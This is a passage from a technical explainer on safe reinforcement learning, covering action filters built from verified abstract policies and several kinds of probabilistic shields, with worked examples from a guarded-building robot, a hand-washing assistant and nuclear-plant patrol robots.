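PRISM has established that, under policy C, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.7806 and earns an expected reward of 4.50. These results apply to the Markov chain produced by fixing the abstract model's options with policy C. Because the chain uses the hidden-strip probabilities, it describes a robot that has already learned the safest place to cross each doorway. It also assumes that the robot completes every option unless a camera detects it, so it has no state for a robot that wanders around a room for ever.

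The proof applies to the formula as written, which may differ from what the owners meant. Mason and colleagues described the second constraint as collecting more than two flags before reaching the goal, but their formula, R>2 [ F goal ], also counts 1 for the goal. Policy A satisfies the formula with an expected reward of 2.85, although the robot collects 1.95 flags on average and never more than two. The thesis words the constraint as an expected reward greater than 2, which matches the formula.

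Time limits need similar care because one step in the abstract model is a whole option. F≤20 goal would therefore mean reaching the goal within 20 moves between locations, which might take the robot hundreds of low-level steps.

None of the calculations uses the 14,976 low-level states. In the full task, the trained robot reaches the goal with probability 0.7806 if it follows policy C's route and moves between abstract states with the probabilities in the chain.

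## Turning the abstract policy into limits on the learner

To enforce an abstract policy on a learning robot, the York group uses an action filter, a rule that removes certain low-level actions in certain low-level states. The robot then runs ordinary Q-learning with the remaining actions.

### The action filter

Let π̄(s̄) be the option that the abstract policy chooses in abstract state s̄. In Mason's definition, the filter removes action a in low-level state s if a can lead to a low-level state s′ with

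z(s′) ≠ z(s) and T̄(z(s), π̄(z(s)), z(s′)) = 0

In words, the action could take the robot into a different abstract state, and the chosen option never leads there.

Mason's example is the position (5, 9) in hall A, one step north of the start and just below the doorway to room A. When the robot is there at the beginning of a mission under policy A, its abstract state is "in hall A with no flags" and the policy's option is "go to room D". A step north would take the robot into room A, where "go to room D" never leads, so the filter removes that step. The other steps stay available because they keep the robot in hall A. When the robot returns from room D with that room's flag, the option in hall A changes to "go to hall B". The filter then allows steps through the doorway to hall B and blocks steps into room D, and the step north from (5, 9) remains blocked.

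"Can lead" covers any outcome with a probability above zero. If the floor were slippery and a step east from (5, 9) had a 1% chance of carrying the robot into room A, the filter would remove that step too. The designer therefore needs to know which steps could cross which doorways, but not how likely each outcome is.

Taken literally, the rule would also block the robot from doorways it is supposed to use. In the abstract model, the robot holds flag B as soon as it enters room B, so "go to room B" has zero probability of leading to "in room B without flag B". The real robot is in that state after its first step through the doorway. The rule works if it compares only locations, not flags, which fits Mason's remark that the limits in this task concern only which rooms the robot can enter.

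In the hand-washing task, the same rule would remove no actions. A person can make progress or a mistake with or without a voice prompt, so prompting and staying silent lead to the same abstract states, only with different probabilities. The designer therefore has to match actions to options directly. When the abstract policy gives no prompt, the filter removes all the voice prompts. When the policy gives a prompt, the filter removes the option to stay silent, and the learner chooses which voice to use.

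A filter also needs an option for every state the robot can reach, including states the proof did not cover. A robot that has just entered room D is briefly in room D without flag D. The abstract model never reaches that state, so the random search could give the state's parameter any value without changing the result of the check. If the value is "go to the goal", the filter lets the robot finish its mission with no flags. A well-trained robot would still pick up the flag, but only because the flag earns a reward.

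### What the filter leaves open

The filter checks only whether an abstract transition has probability zero, but the constraint P≥0.75 [ F goal ] depends on how large the nonzero probabilities are. The filter leaves a doorway open whether the camera there catches the robot 5% or 15% of the time.

The robot can therefore cross a permitted doorway in any of its three strips, since all of them lead from the same hall to the same room. It can also cross more often than the abstract model assumes. Under policy A, the robot in the model enters room B once and leaves once. The real robot can enter, turn back before it reaches the flag, leave, and enter again, and each crossing agrees with the option for its current state. After ten crossings in the hidden strip, the probability that it is still free is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

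The filter also does not make the robot leave its current location. It always allows a step that stays within the same location, so the robot can circle in hall A forever. No camera will detect it there, but a robot that never reaches its destination fails the constraint, as does one that is captured.

### When the robot cannot follow its option

In the hand-washing task, once the person has made the maximum number of mistakes, the filter is designed to remove every action except calling the caregiver.

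In the building, the filter will rarely remove every action, because steps within a room are always allowed. It could do so on a slippery floor, at a spot where each of the four steps might carry the robot through a forbidden doorway. The rule has no fallback for such a state, so the designer has to add one, such as having the robot stand still and alert an operator.

A more likely problem is an option that the robot cannot carry out. Mason mentions an abstract policy that prescribes a move that does not exist in the low-level task. Suppose the door between hall B and room C is locked, and the robot is in hall B under policy C. The filter has closed the doorways to hall A and room B, so the robot can still move around but cannot leave the hall. It does so until the run reaches its time limit, and its probability of reaching the goal is zero. Training longer does not help, because the abstract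 model is wrong, and the designer has to correct it before generating a new policy.

### Results in the guarded building

The York group trained robots without a filter and with filters for policies A, B and C. In each case they repeated the training five times and then ran each trained robot through 10,000 missions. All the robots used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell to zero.

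| Filter | Training episodes | Verified probability of reaching the goal | Measured probability | Measured expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20,000,000 | – | 0.72 | 4.01 |
| policy A | 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.85 |
| policy B | 100,000 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 3.62 |
| policy C | 100,000 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 4.50 |

The robots with filters satisfied both constraints and matched the verified figures, so they had evidently found the hidden strips. If even one of the five robots under policy A had used the partial-view strip for one of its two crossings, the average would have dropped to about 0.89. The standard errors also support this. For policy A, Mason and colleagues report 0.0012, about what chance alone would produce if all five robots behaved identically. Without a filter, the standard error was 0.0073, more than three times what chance would produce, so those five robots had learned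 different behaviour.

The filter made learning much faster. The detection probabilities of neighbouring strips differ by only a few percentage points, so the robot needs many crossings to tell them apart. It also has to relearn each doorway for every combination of flags, because each combination is a separate set of states. Without a filter, 4 guarded doorways, 2 directions and 64 combinations make 512 cases. The verified route has two cases under policy A and four under policy B or C. Some of the difference in speed may have come from exploration rates, however. The robots without a filter took a random action with probability 0.8, while the others started at 0.6 and reduced the rate to zero.

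The rewards make it unlikely that a robot without a filter would come to satisfy the constraints, though Mason allows that it might with a vast amount of further training. Consider a robot in hall A that has collected every flag except A. Leaving for the goal earns 1. If it first visits room A through the hidden strip, it can expect 0.94 for the flag and 0.88 for the goal, minus 0.12 for the risk of capture, or about 1.71 in total (ignoring discounting). The other guarded rooms are worth visiting for the same reason. A perfectly trained robot would therefore try to collect all six flags, and its probability of reaching the goal would be 0.94² × 0.95⁴ × 0.93² ≈ 0.62, so more training would take this probability further below 0.75.

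### Results in the hand-washing task

Here the probability of calling the caregiver must be between 0.05 and 0.2. The learner receives a reward of −300 for calling, −1 for a prompt, and 500 for completing the task. Without a filter, it learned to prompt the person often, 8.31 times on average, and to call with a probability of only 0.0004.

| Filter | Verified probability of calling | Measured probability | Average number of prompts |
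|---|---|---|---|
| policy A | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.17 |
| policy B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.70 |
| policy C | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.38 |

All three filters kept the system within the limits. Mason and colleagues attribute the small difference under policy C to incomplete learning and expect further training to remove it. The difference is in the expected direction, since a less effective voice leads to more mistakes and therefore more calls. It didn't break the constraint because the limit was 0.2. With a limit of 0.175, policy C would have passed verification, but the trained system would have broken the constraint.

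The filter slowed learning in this task. The system needed about 100 million episodes with a filter and one million without, because the abstract policies forbid prompts in many states, so the system had fewer chances to compare voices.

### Risk-sensitive learning as an alternative

Mason also tested a version of Q-learning in which a parameter k, between −1 and 1, sets the agent's attitude to risk. With k = 0, the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning. If k is positive, outcomes that are worse than expected change the Q-values more, and outcomes that are better than expected change them less. The next table gives some of the results for the guarded building.

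| k | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.47 | 4.37 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 4.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 3.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 3.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 2.70 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Every value of k tested from 0.2 to 0.7 satisfied both constraints, so a robot in this building can comply without a filter. The results were slightly worse than with the filters. At k = 0.2, for example, the robot was a little less safe than under policy B and earned 0.22 less. More importantly, the limit of 0.75 doesn't determine a value for k, so Mason had to try one value after another, each with the same training settings as for the robots without a filter, and test the results.

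In the hand-washing task, only values of k between about 0.844 and 0.879 kept the probability of a call within its limits, and the person still heard at least seven prompts on average. Mason attributes even this result to unfinished training. As k changed, a fully trained system would switch abruptly from never calling the caregiver to always calling at once, because one of the two has the higher value for any given k.

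He also tried a learner that assumes the worst possible outcome of every action. In the building, it walked straight to the goal and ignored even flag D, which it could have collected without any risk. In the hand-washing task, it called the caregiver immediately every time.

### A robot that crosses in direct view

The York robots kept to their verified probabilities because they learned where to cross. Suppose another robot follows policy A under the same filter but crosses in direct view of the camera. It visits the same rooms in the same order and never attempts a forbidden step. Its probability of reaching the goal is 0.85² ≈ 0.72, below the limit of 0.75. The next table gives the same calculation for the other policies and strips.

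| Strip used at every guarded doorway | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| partial view | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| direct view | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

All three policies violate the constraint in direct view, although PRISM verified them. The partial-view row also applies to a robot that picks a strip at random for each crossing, because the three detection probabilities average to the middle one. Such a robot would satisfy the constraint only under policy A.

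The expected rewards would be lower as well, at 2.57, 2.99 and 3.64 in direct view, but still above 2, so an owner who checked only the rewards would not notice the violation.

The wider the margin by which a policy passed, the more imperfect learning it can tolerate. Under policy A, the robot can make one of its two crossings in direct view and still reach the goal with probability 0.81. Policy B tolerates one crossing in partial view but none in direct view. Policy C passed by only 0.03, so if the robot makes just one of its four crossings in partial view, the probability falls to 0.74 or lower. Owners who want the most flags therefore depend most on complete training.

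A robot could end up in the wrong strip if training stops too early. As a rough guide, it would need to cross each strip about 430 times to have an 80% chance of telling a detection probability of 0.05 from one of 0.10 at the usual 5% significance level. The guards would capture it about 65 times in the process, and it would have to repeat the crossings for each doorway, direction and combination of flags on its route. In a simulator, this takes only computing time.

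Discounting is another possible cause, and longer training does not remove it. An agent that discounts future rewards may prefer a dangerous crossing nearby to a safe one further away. Suppose the rest of the mission is worth 1 once the robot is through the doorway, and capture is worth −1. Crossing in direct view is then worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, and crossing in the hidden strip is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. With a discount factor of 0.99, a detour of n steps reduces the value of the hidden strip to 0.90 × 0.99ⁿ, which is below 0.70 when n is more than 25. This did not matter in the York building, where the strips are next to each other. If the safe door were at the far end of a long corridor, however, even a perfectly trained robot could choose the unsafe door, and a designer who had assumed the safe one would have verified the wrong probability.

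### Constraints during and after learning

Mason and colleagues write that the agent can explore the restricted task "without violating any of the constraints", but they warn in the same paper that "suboptimal RL policies may not satisfy the safety requirements". An agent's policy is normally suboptimal while it is still learning, so for a constraint like P≥0.75 [ F goal ] the warning applies for most of training.

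The claim does hold for constraints that depend only on which abstract states the robot enters. Under policies A, B and C, for example, the filter keeps the robot out of room A from its first step, even while it chooses actions at random. This satisfies P≤0 [ F RoomA ], which requires that the robot never enter room A. The filter depends on the robot knowing where it is and the designer knowing which steps lead through the doorway, but not on anything the robot has learned.

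Constraints on reaching something, or on the size of a probability, hold only once the robot has learned enough. Until then, random exploration makes violations more likely. Suppose the robot has just stepped into room B and takes a random action with probability 0.6. One of the four directions leads back through the guarded doorway, so the robot has at least a 15% chance of stepping back immediately and passing the camera again.

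A formula such as P≥0.95 [ ¬RoomA U goal ] combines both kinds of requirement. The filter keeps the robot out of room A immediately, but the robot may need a long time to learn to reach the goal with probability at least 0.95.

The hand-washing task has a constraint of each type. Poorer voices lead to more calls to the caregiver, so a policy that meets the lower limit of 0.05 with the best voice should also meet it with poorer ones, and this limit holds during learning. The upper limit of 0.2 does not, because a system still trying out poor voices may call too often.

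Even a constraint that holds during training allows some failures. If a robot under policy A used the hidden strip from the first episode and completed every mission it could, the guards would still capture it about 9,750 times in 100,000 episodes. The owners of an expensive robot would have to train it in a simulator with detection probabilities similar to those in the real building.

### Verifying the worst crossing

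The designer can avoid relying on the learner's choice of strip by putting the direct-view probabilities into the abstract model. A policy that passes verification is then safe wherever the robot crosses, including during training. The robot still has to complete its route and cross each doorway only as often as the model assumes.

The drawback is that no policy with fixed options would pass, including these three. The designer would reject policy A even though the trained robots in the York experiments reached the goal 90% of the time.

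The owners could lower their limit from 0.75 to 0.72, and policy A would pass. Or they could find out which part of each doorway is in direct view and block those steps as well. The worst remaining strip would then be the one in partial view, and policy A's probability would be 0.81, above the original limit. This second option requires a survey of the cameras, which the York group assumed the designer did not have.

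The owners could also use the coin toss from the previous section, which chooses between leaving with flag D and visiting room B first. A single filter cannot enforce this random choice, but the designer can train one robot controller for each route and toss the coin before every mission. Even with direct-view crossings, the robot then meets both constraints on average over the missions, though it does not meet both on the missions that include room B.

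### Several robots

*Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to two robots that patrol a simulated nuclear power plant. The robots have to visit each of six rooms at least three times, and room 4 contains dangerous levels of radiation. The constraints require a probability of at least 0.8 of completing the patrol, a remaining battery level of at least 0.35, and a total risk of radiation damage of at most 0.20.

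The risk of a visit to room 4 depends on the route. It is 0.03 if the robot enters and leaves by hallway A, 0.07 if it uses hallway D both ways, and 0.04 if it uses A one way and D the other. The abstract model adds up the risks of all the visits, which makes the check a little stricter than necessary. Three visits using hallway D both ways would count as 0.21 and break the limit, although the actual probability of damage is 1 − 0.93³ ≈ 0.196 if the visits are independent.

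The abstract policy is a list of moves, each specifying a robot, the room it should leave and the room it should enter. The filter removes any move not listed for a robot from that robot's choices. In the experiment, this gave each robot two rooms of its own and two that it shared with the other robot.

For battery use, Riley and colleagues made the opposite assumption to the one in the guarded building. They calculated the battery use of every move between rooms from the longest distance the robot might have to travel, so even a robot that has not yet found the shortest path uses no more battery on a move than the model predicts.

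The robots trained for 200 episodes with the limits and 200 without. Without them, the robots needed more than 150 episodes before they could complete the patrol consistently, and one robot's battery often ran out before the patrol was complete. Their final policy completed the patrol with a total risk of 0.09, the lowest possible for three visits, but it broke the battery constraint. With the limits, the robots learned to complete the patrol sooner, met the battery requirement from very early on, and never exceeded the permitted risk. Their risk was steady but higher than the minimum, because the limits only required it to stay below 0.20.

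These robots had less opportunity to go wrong than the one in the guarded building. They chose their next patrol point and the hallway they took to it, and the risk of entering room 4 depended on the hallway, so the filter could control that risk directly. In the guarded building, the risk depends on a strip that the abstract model does not distinguish. The number of visits still matters, because if the limits specify only which robot may enter room 4, and not how often, a seventh visit by the safest route would take the total risk to 0.21.

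Riley's later doctoral thesis, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (2022), separates safety requirements, which should hold throughout, from functional requirements, such as completing the patrol, which should hold by the time the robots' behaviour has settled. Meeting either kind depends on accurate prior knowledge and enough training. This division suits the power plant, where the risk depends on moves that the filter controls, but not the guarded building, where avoiding capture is a safety requirement that depends on what the robot has learned.

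In one of Riley's experiments, a penalty was a poor substitute for the limits. Two robots had to visit eight patrol points while keeping their total risk of damage to at most 0.10. Over five training runs of 300 episodes each, robots without a filter learned to save battery and finished with more than 30% between them. They received a penalty whenever radiation damaged them, but they still broke the risk limit repeatedly, even late in training.

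With several robots, it is also harder to know when learning is complete. In the 2021 experiment, each robot learned independently and treated the other as part of its surroundings. When one robot changes its behaviour, the probabilities the other faces change too, so the convergence theorem for Q-learning no longer applies. The robots may still learn to cooperate well, as they did in the power plant. But if a constraint depends on optimal behaviour, the designer has no proof that more training will produce it.

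## Shields that permit many policies

An action filter built from a single abstract policy forbids a lot of safe behaviour. With the hidden-strip figures, the robot could visit any of eight sets of guarded rooms (counting the empty set) and still reach the goal with probability at least 0.75. The filter for policy A allows only one of them. If room A held something valuable that the designer didn't know about, a robot under policy A, B or C would never find it, because all three policies keep the robot out of that room.

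A shield permits every action after which the agent can still meet the constraint, so the designer doesn't have to guess which route will earn the most reward. The shield's model can leave out the rewards and the flags when the constraint is the limit on capture.

### The classical shield

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues rules out an event altogether. The designer supplies a safety rule and an abstraction of the environment, both written as automata, which are machines that change state as they read the agent's actions and observations. The rule can be as simple as "the water level never falls below one litre" or involve time, as in "an open valve stays open for at least three seconds". The abstraction must be conservative, but it can be finite even if the real environment has infinitely many states.

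A program combines the two automata into a game between the environment and the agent. In each turn, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and the agent replies with an action. The agent loses if the game enters an unsafe state. To solve the game, the program first marks the unsafe states as lost. It then also marks as lost every state from which the environment can force the game into a lost state in one turn, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The remaining states are the winning region. There, the shield permits every action that keeps the game inside the region, whatever the environment does next.

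Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Suppose the car can change its speed by at most 1 at each step, and then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. At speed 4 it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 free cells to stop. If it has 7 free cells and brakes, it slows to speed 3 with 4 cells left and needs only 3 of them. If it holds its speed, it has 3 cells left and needs 6, so it will go over the edge two steps later even with full braking. The shield therefore blocks every action except braking, although no action would take the car over the edge in the next step.

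A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A shield that acts before the choice gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, as the York filter does. A shield that acts afterwards lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. This second kind works with any learning algorithm, whereas a list of safe actions requires an algorithm that can ignore part of its action set. However, replacing actions can distort learning, because the agent may credit the action it proposed with the result of the action that replaced it.

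If the abstraction is correct and the agent starts in the winning region, it never reaches a bad state, during training or afterwards, however badly it has learned. The shield also never interferes with a policy that already obeys the rule. It can provide both guarantees because an action's safety depends only on the current state, not on what the agent did before or would do in other states.

In the guarded building, this shield would be far too strict. Every camera has some chance of detecting the robot, so the shield would close all four guarded doorways. The robot could only collect flag D and walk to the goal, which earns exactly 2 and fails the second constraint.

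### Thresholds for single actions

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, allow some risk. They define the risk of an action as the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. In other words, they assume that the agent takes this action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits action a if

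δ · risk(a) ≤ risk(safest action)

where the designer picks δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 0.02, the limit is 0.04. The comparison is relative because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit would leave the agent with nothing to do. The safest action always passes the test, so the agent always has a move.

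The researchers tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man and on service robots in a warehouse. Their safety models included the positions of the agent and its adversaries but not the rewards still to collect, which made them at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full models. To predict how the adversaries would move, the researchers counted their moves in small training arenas, grouped by the agent's approximate direction and distance. Agents with the shield committed fewer violations and needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn.

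The relative test has a weakness when a completely safe action exists. The right-hand side is then zero, so any δ above zero blocks every action with any risk, and the shield is as strict as the classical one. This would happen in the guarded building, since the robot in hall A can always leave through room D.

An absolute limit avoids this. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) permit an action if its risk is at most a fixed threshold. If no action qualifies, they permit only the least risky ones. They tried the method in an extended version of MiniGrid, a library of simple grid worlds. In one task, the agent has to cross slippery tiles beside lava, where it slips north or south with probability 0.1, depending on how the tile tilts. It receives 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava.

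The researchers trained agents with a shield threshold of 0.01, with a threshold of 0.001, and without a shield, five times each. In effect, each threshold set a minimum distance from the lava. Agents with either shield earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Agents without a shield eventually earned reasonable rewards, but they kept falling in throughout training.

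In a second task, an adversary patrolled the grid, and the shield had a threshold of zero. The shield assumed the worst possible behaviour from the adversary, which actually followed a fixed route. Agents with this shield soon learned to reach the goal and avoid capture, while agents without it earned low rewards throughout and kept being captured.

In both tasks, the software generated the safety model directly from the environment, so the results show how well a shield works when its model is right, but not when a designer has simplified the task or misjudged a probability.

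### How small risks add up

Pranger and Könighofer describe their shields as provably enforcing the threshold, which applies to only one action at a time. Suppose a shield in the guarded building permits any option with a risk of at most 0.25. Entering room B and leaving through the hidden strip has a risk of 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10, so the shield permits it every time. After three visits, the probability that the robot is still free is 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74, which is below the owners' limit. Even with a threshold of 0.001, an agent that takes a hundred separate risks of that size has a violation probability of about 0.095.

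The relative test has the same problem. Heck, Macák and colleagues give a three-step example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. At each of the first two steps, the agent can choose a safe action or one that leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The last step carries a risk of 0.1 whatever the agent does. Suppose the risk limit for the whole run is 0.2. An agent that takes one of the optional risks fails with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is within the limit, but taking both raises the probability to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is above it.

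At each of the first two steps, the safer action has a risk of 0.1 and the riskier one has a risk of 0.19. Because 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095, which is less than 0.1, a shield with δ = 0.5 permits the riskier action both times. The shield uses only the current state, so its decision at the second step doesn't depend on whether the agent has already taken a risk. A stricter δ would block the riskier action at both steps, although the agent could safely take it once, at either step.

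### Why no shield can be perfect

A shield with memory would handle this example correctly, but memory isn't enough in general. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

In their example, a fair coin toss sends the agent left or right. On each side it has a choice between a safe door and a deadly one, and the limit on the probability of death is 0.5. Consider three agents:

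| Agent | Choice on the left | Choice on the right | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deadly | safe | 0.5 |
| 2 | safe | deadly | 0.5 |
| 3 | deadly | deadly | 1 |

Agents 1 and 2 meet the limit, so a shield that doesn't interfere with safe policies must let agent 1 through the deadly door on the left and agent 2 through the deadly door on the right. But the shield gets the same information when agent 3 is on the left as it did with agent 1, and the same information when agent 3 is on the right as it did with agent 2. It therefore lets agent 3 through either deadly door, and agent 3 always dies. Closing either of these doors would interfere with a safe agent.

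Enforcing the limit is difficult because it applies to all the runs an agent might have, while the shield observes only one. The shield has to permit or block actions on the left without information about what the agent would have done on the right. The same argument works for other limits. For a limit of 0.1, for example, the task can begin with a random step that ends the run safely with probability 0.8 and otherwise leads to the coin toss.

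This doesn't contradict the guarantee for the classical shield, whose limit is zero. With that limit, agents 1 and 2 are both unsafe, so the shield can close both deadly doors without interfering with any safe policy.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield therefore needs an assumption about how the agent would have acted in the runs the shield doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible, and a pessimistic one, which assumes it would have acted as dangerously as possible.

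The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken:

Σ Pr(run up to step k) · [ risk of the chosen action − risk of the safest action ]

The sum covers the steps so far, with each term weighted by the probability of reaching that step. The total may not exceed the limit minus the lowest risk achievable from the start. In the three-step example, this allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first risky action uses 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09 of it. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, bringing the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it and the agent fails with probability 0.19.

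The pessimistic shield starts from the worst possible behaviour, which fails with probability 0.271, and requires the agent to lower that probability to 0.2. It therefore blocks a risky action at the first step. The safe action lowers the worst-case failure probability to 0.19, and the shield then permits a risky action at the second step.

The two shields differ more sharply in the coin-toss task. The optimistic shield has an allowance of 0.5, and the deadly door on either side uses up exactly 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in a run that goes that way. The shield therefore permits both doors, and agent 3 always dies. The pessimistic shield closes both doors, so the probability of death is zero, although the owners would have accepted 0.5.

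The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but in general it doesn't guarantee the limit. It guarantees only that the agent's behavior in any single run is consistent with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield always guarantees the limit, but it blocks many safe policies.

### Building a shield from experience

Some shields between these two extremes guarantee the limit and permit as many policies as they can. In the coin-toss task, a shield could open the deadly door on the left and close the one on the right, or the reverse. Neither version can permit more policies without breaking the limit. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated and prove that one always exists, but their proof doesn't show how to compute it.

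The program instead builds the shield step by step, starting with one that permits only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of what an agent tried to do, where each entry contains the history of a run up to some point and the choice the agent made next. For each entry, the program calculates the highest risk any agent could create if the shield also permitted that choice. If this worst-case risk is within the limit, the program adds the choice to the shield, and otherwise it skips it. In the coin-toss example, if the log begins with the deadly door on the left, permitting it gives a worst-case risk of 0.5, so the program adds it. Permitting the deadly door on the right as well would raise the risk to 1, so the program skips that one. The order of the log therefore matters, because adding a risky but useless choice early can leave too little room under the limit for a valuable one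 later.

The program can also build the shield while the agent is running. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent tries it, and may permit it from the next episode onwards. The program must wait until an episode ends before updating the shield. If it updated the shield mid-episode, it would permit whichever deadly door the agent faced after the coin toss, and the agent would die every time.

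The researchers compared the shields on several small tasks, and the table shows two of these tasks. In the first, a power manager has to serve as many requests as possible before the battery runs out, and the agent's only objective is reward. In the second, an agent moves along a slippery corridor with a pit, choosing its actions at random. The version of the threshold shield tested here uses the difference between two risks, not their ratio.

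| Shield | Power manager (limit 0.05): failure probability | Actions allowed | Corridor (limit 0.1): failure probability | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.479 | – | 0.733 | – |
| classical | 0.000 | 77% | 0.000 | 12% |
| threshold | 0.479 | 100% | 0.000 | 12% |
| optimistic | 0.161 | 100% | 0.732 | 100% |
| pessimistic | 0.000 | 77% | 0.000 | 12% |
| built while running | 0.047 | 84% | 0.098 | 15% |
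| built from a log | 0.050 | 85% | 0.100 | 15% |

The threshold shield either blocked nothing or blocked as much as the classical one. The optimistic shield hardly protected the random agent. A random walk can unfold in so many ways that each run has a tiny probability, so the risks along it add little to the total. In the power-management task, the optimistic shield allowed every action, so its lower failure figure probably comes from how the researchers measured it. They simulated 50-step episodes for the optimistic shield, the pessimistic shield and the shield built while running, but used a model checker to compute the figures for the other shields.

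The two shields built from experience used most of the permitted risk without exceeding it. In a delivery task with a reward-seeking drone and a risk limit of 0.2, the classical shield allowed 21% of the agent's actions, the shield built while running allowed 54%, and the one built from a log allowed 66%. The log didn't help with an agent that flew the drone at random, because such an agent seldom repeats the same history, so permission for one history rarely applies again. A variant that based permission only on the current state allowed 81% of that agent's actions, compared with 72%, but it was often stricter than the other shields elsewhere.

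These shields also need more computing resources. In the experiments, they used up to about 430 megabytes of memory, compared with at most 14 megabytes for the simpler shields. The version built at runtime still answered at least 700 queries per second. All the shields in the comparison require a model with the correct transition probabilities.

### Violation budgets

Another way to guarantee a limit is to give the agent a budget for violations and let it decide where to use it. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced such a shield for tasks where the designer knows the safety-relevant transition probabilities. The method adds safety information to each state and keeps the agent within the limit throughout training, without ruling out the best safe policy. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026)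 states the budget rule formally and extends it to models with uncertain probabilities.

The budget b is the probability of violation that the shield still allows over the rest of the run. Before each step, the agent chooses an action and also assigns a new budget to every state that might come next. The shield permits the step if the expected new budget is no larger than the present one:

Σ P(s, a, s′) · b(s′) ≤ b(s)

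Suppose the budget is 0.10 and an action has two equally likely outcomes. The agent can assign 0.05 to one and 0.15 to the other, because 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10. It might do this if the second outcome leads to a place where taking risks earns more reward. It could also assign 0 and 0.20, but not 0.10 and 0.15, which average 0.125.

Each new budget must also be at least the lowest risk achievable from its state. If the safest behaviour after the first outcome has a risk of 0.08, the agent must assign that outcome a budget of at least 0.08, which leaves at most 0.12 for the second. Once the violation has happened, the budget must be 1.

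Under these rules, the budget averaged over all possible runs never rises above its starting value of 0.10. Every run that ends in a violation has a budget of 1 at that point, and no run has a negative budget. This guarantees that at most 10% of runs end in a violation.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield permits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. This is compatible with the impossibility result because the agent gives their shield more information. In the coin-toss task, the agent has to divide its budget of 0.5 before the coin lands. Agent 1 assigns 1 to the left and 0 to the right, and agent 2 does the reverse. Agent 3 would need 1 on both sides, which averages 1 and exceeds the budget, so the shield rejects this division. The shields that Heck and colleagues study receive only the agent's past and its next choice, so they can't distinguish these agents in time.

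The budget makes learning harder, because the same position with a different budget is a different state for the learner, which has to learn how to divide the budget as well as how to act. In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a rule of thumb for the division. When the shield works on an abstract model, their proof that it blocks no safe policy also requires the sequence of abstract states and actions to determine exactly which low-level states the agent has passed through. Without this condition, the shield still guarantees the limit, provided the abstract model is correct, but it may block some safe policies.

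### Avoiding capture and reaching the goal

In the guarded building, the owners accept capture with probability 0.25, so the robot starts with a budget of 0.25. Suppose it crosses doorways only in hall B, where the hidden strips have a detection probability of 0.05. After each crossing without capture, its new budget is (b − 0.05) / 0.95, where b is the budget before the crossing. The budget falls to about 0.21 after one crossing, then to 0.17, 0.13, 0.08 and 0.03. This is too small for a sixth crossing, which would bring the total probability of capture to 0.265.

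After five crossings, however, the robot is inside a guarded room. If the shield is designed only to prevent capture, staying there is safest, because no camera covers the inside of the room. The shield therefore lets the robot in a third time and then never lets it out. The robot meets the limit on capture but fails P≥0.75 [ F goal ].

The designer can prevent this by using a model in which the robot must leave any room it enters. Entering and leaving then has a risk of 0.0975, which is more than the 0.08 left after four crossings, so the shield stops the robot from going through the doorway from the hall. The robot can still reach the goal from the hall without passing another camera, but the shield, like the action filter, doesn't force it to do so.

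This limitation arises because shields enforce safety rules. A run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite step, and the shield can block the action that leads there. A robot that never reaches the goal does not fail at any particular step, because it might still get there later. A shield of this kind also cannot enforce the constraint R>2 [ F goal ], because the robot can avoid every camera and still earn only 2.

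A shield can enforce reaching the goal if the rule sets a deadline. The rule "reach the goal within 500 steps" is broken once the steps run out, so a shield for it would at some point block every action except those that bring the robot closer to the goal. But the shield's model would have to track the number of steps taken, which multiplies the number of states by about 500, and include enough detail to show how far the robot is from the goal. Without a deadline, the robot goes to the goal only because it has learned that doing so brings a reward.

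The budget also depends on the probabilities in the model. Suppose each crossing in direct view carries a 0.15 probability of capture, but the shield deducts only 0.05. The robot can still make five crossings, and its probability of avoiding capture on all five is 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44.

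## How abstraction error adds to the probability of violation

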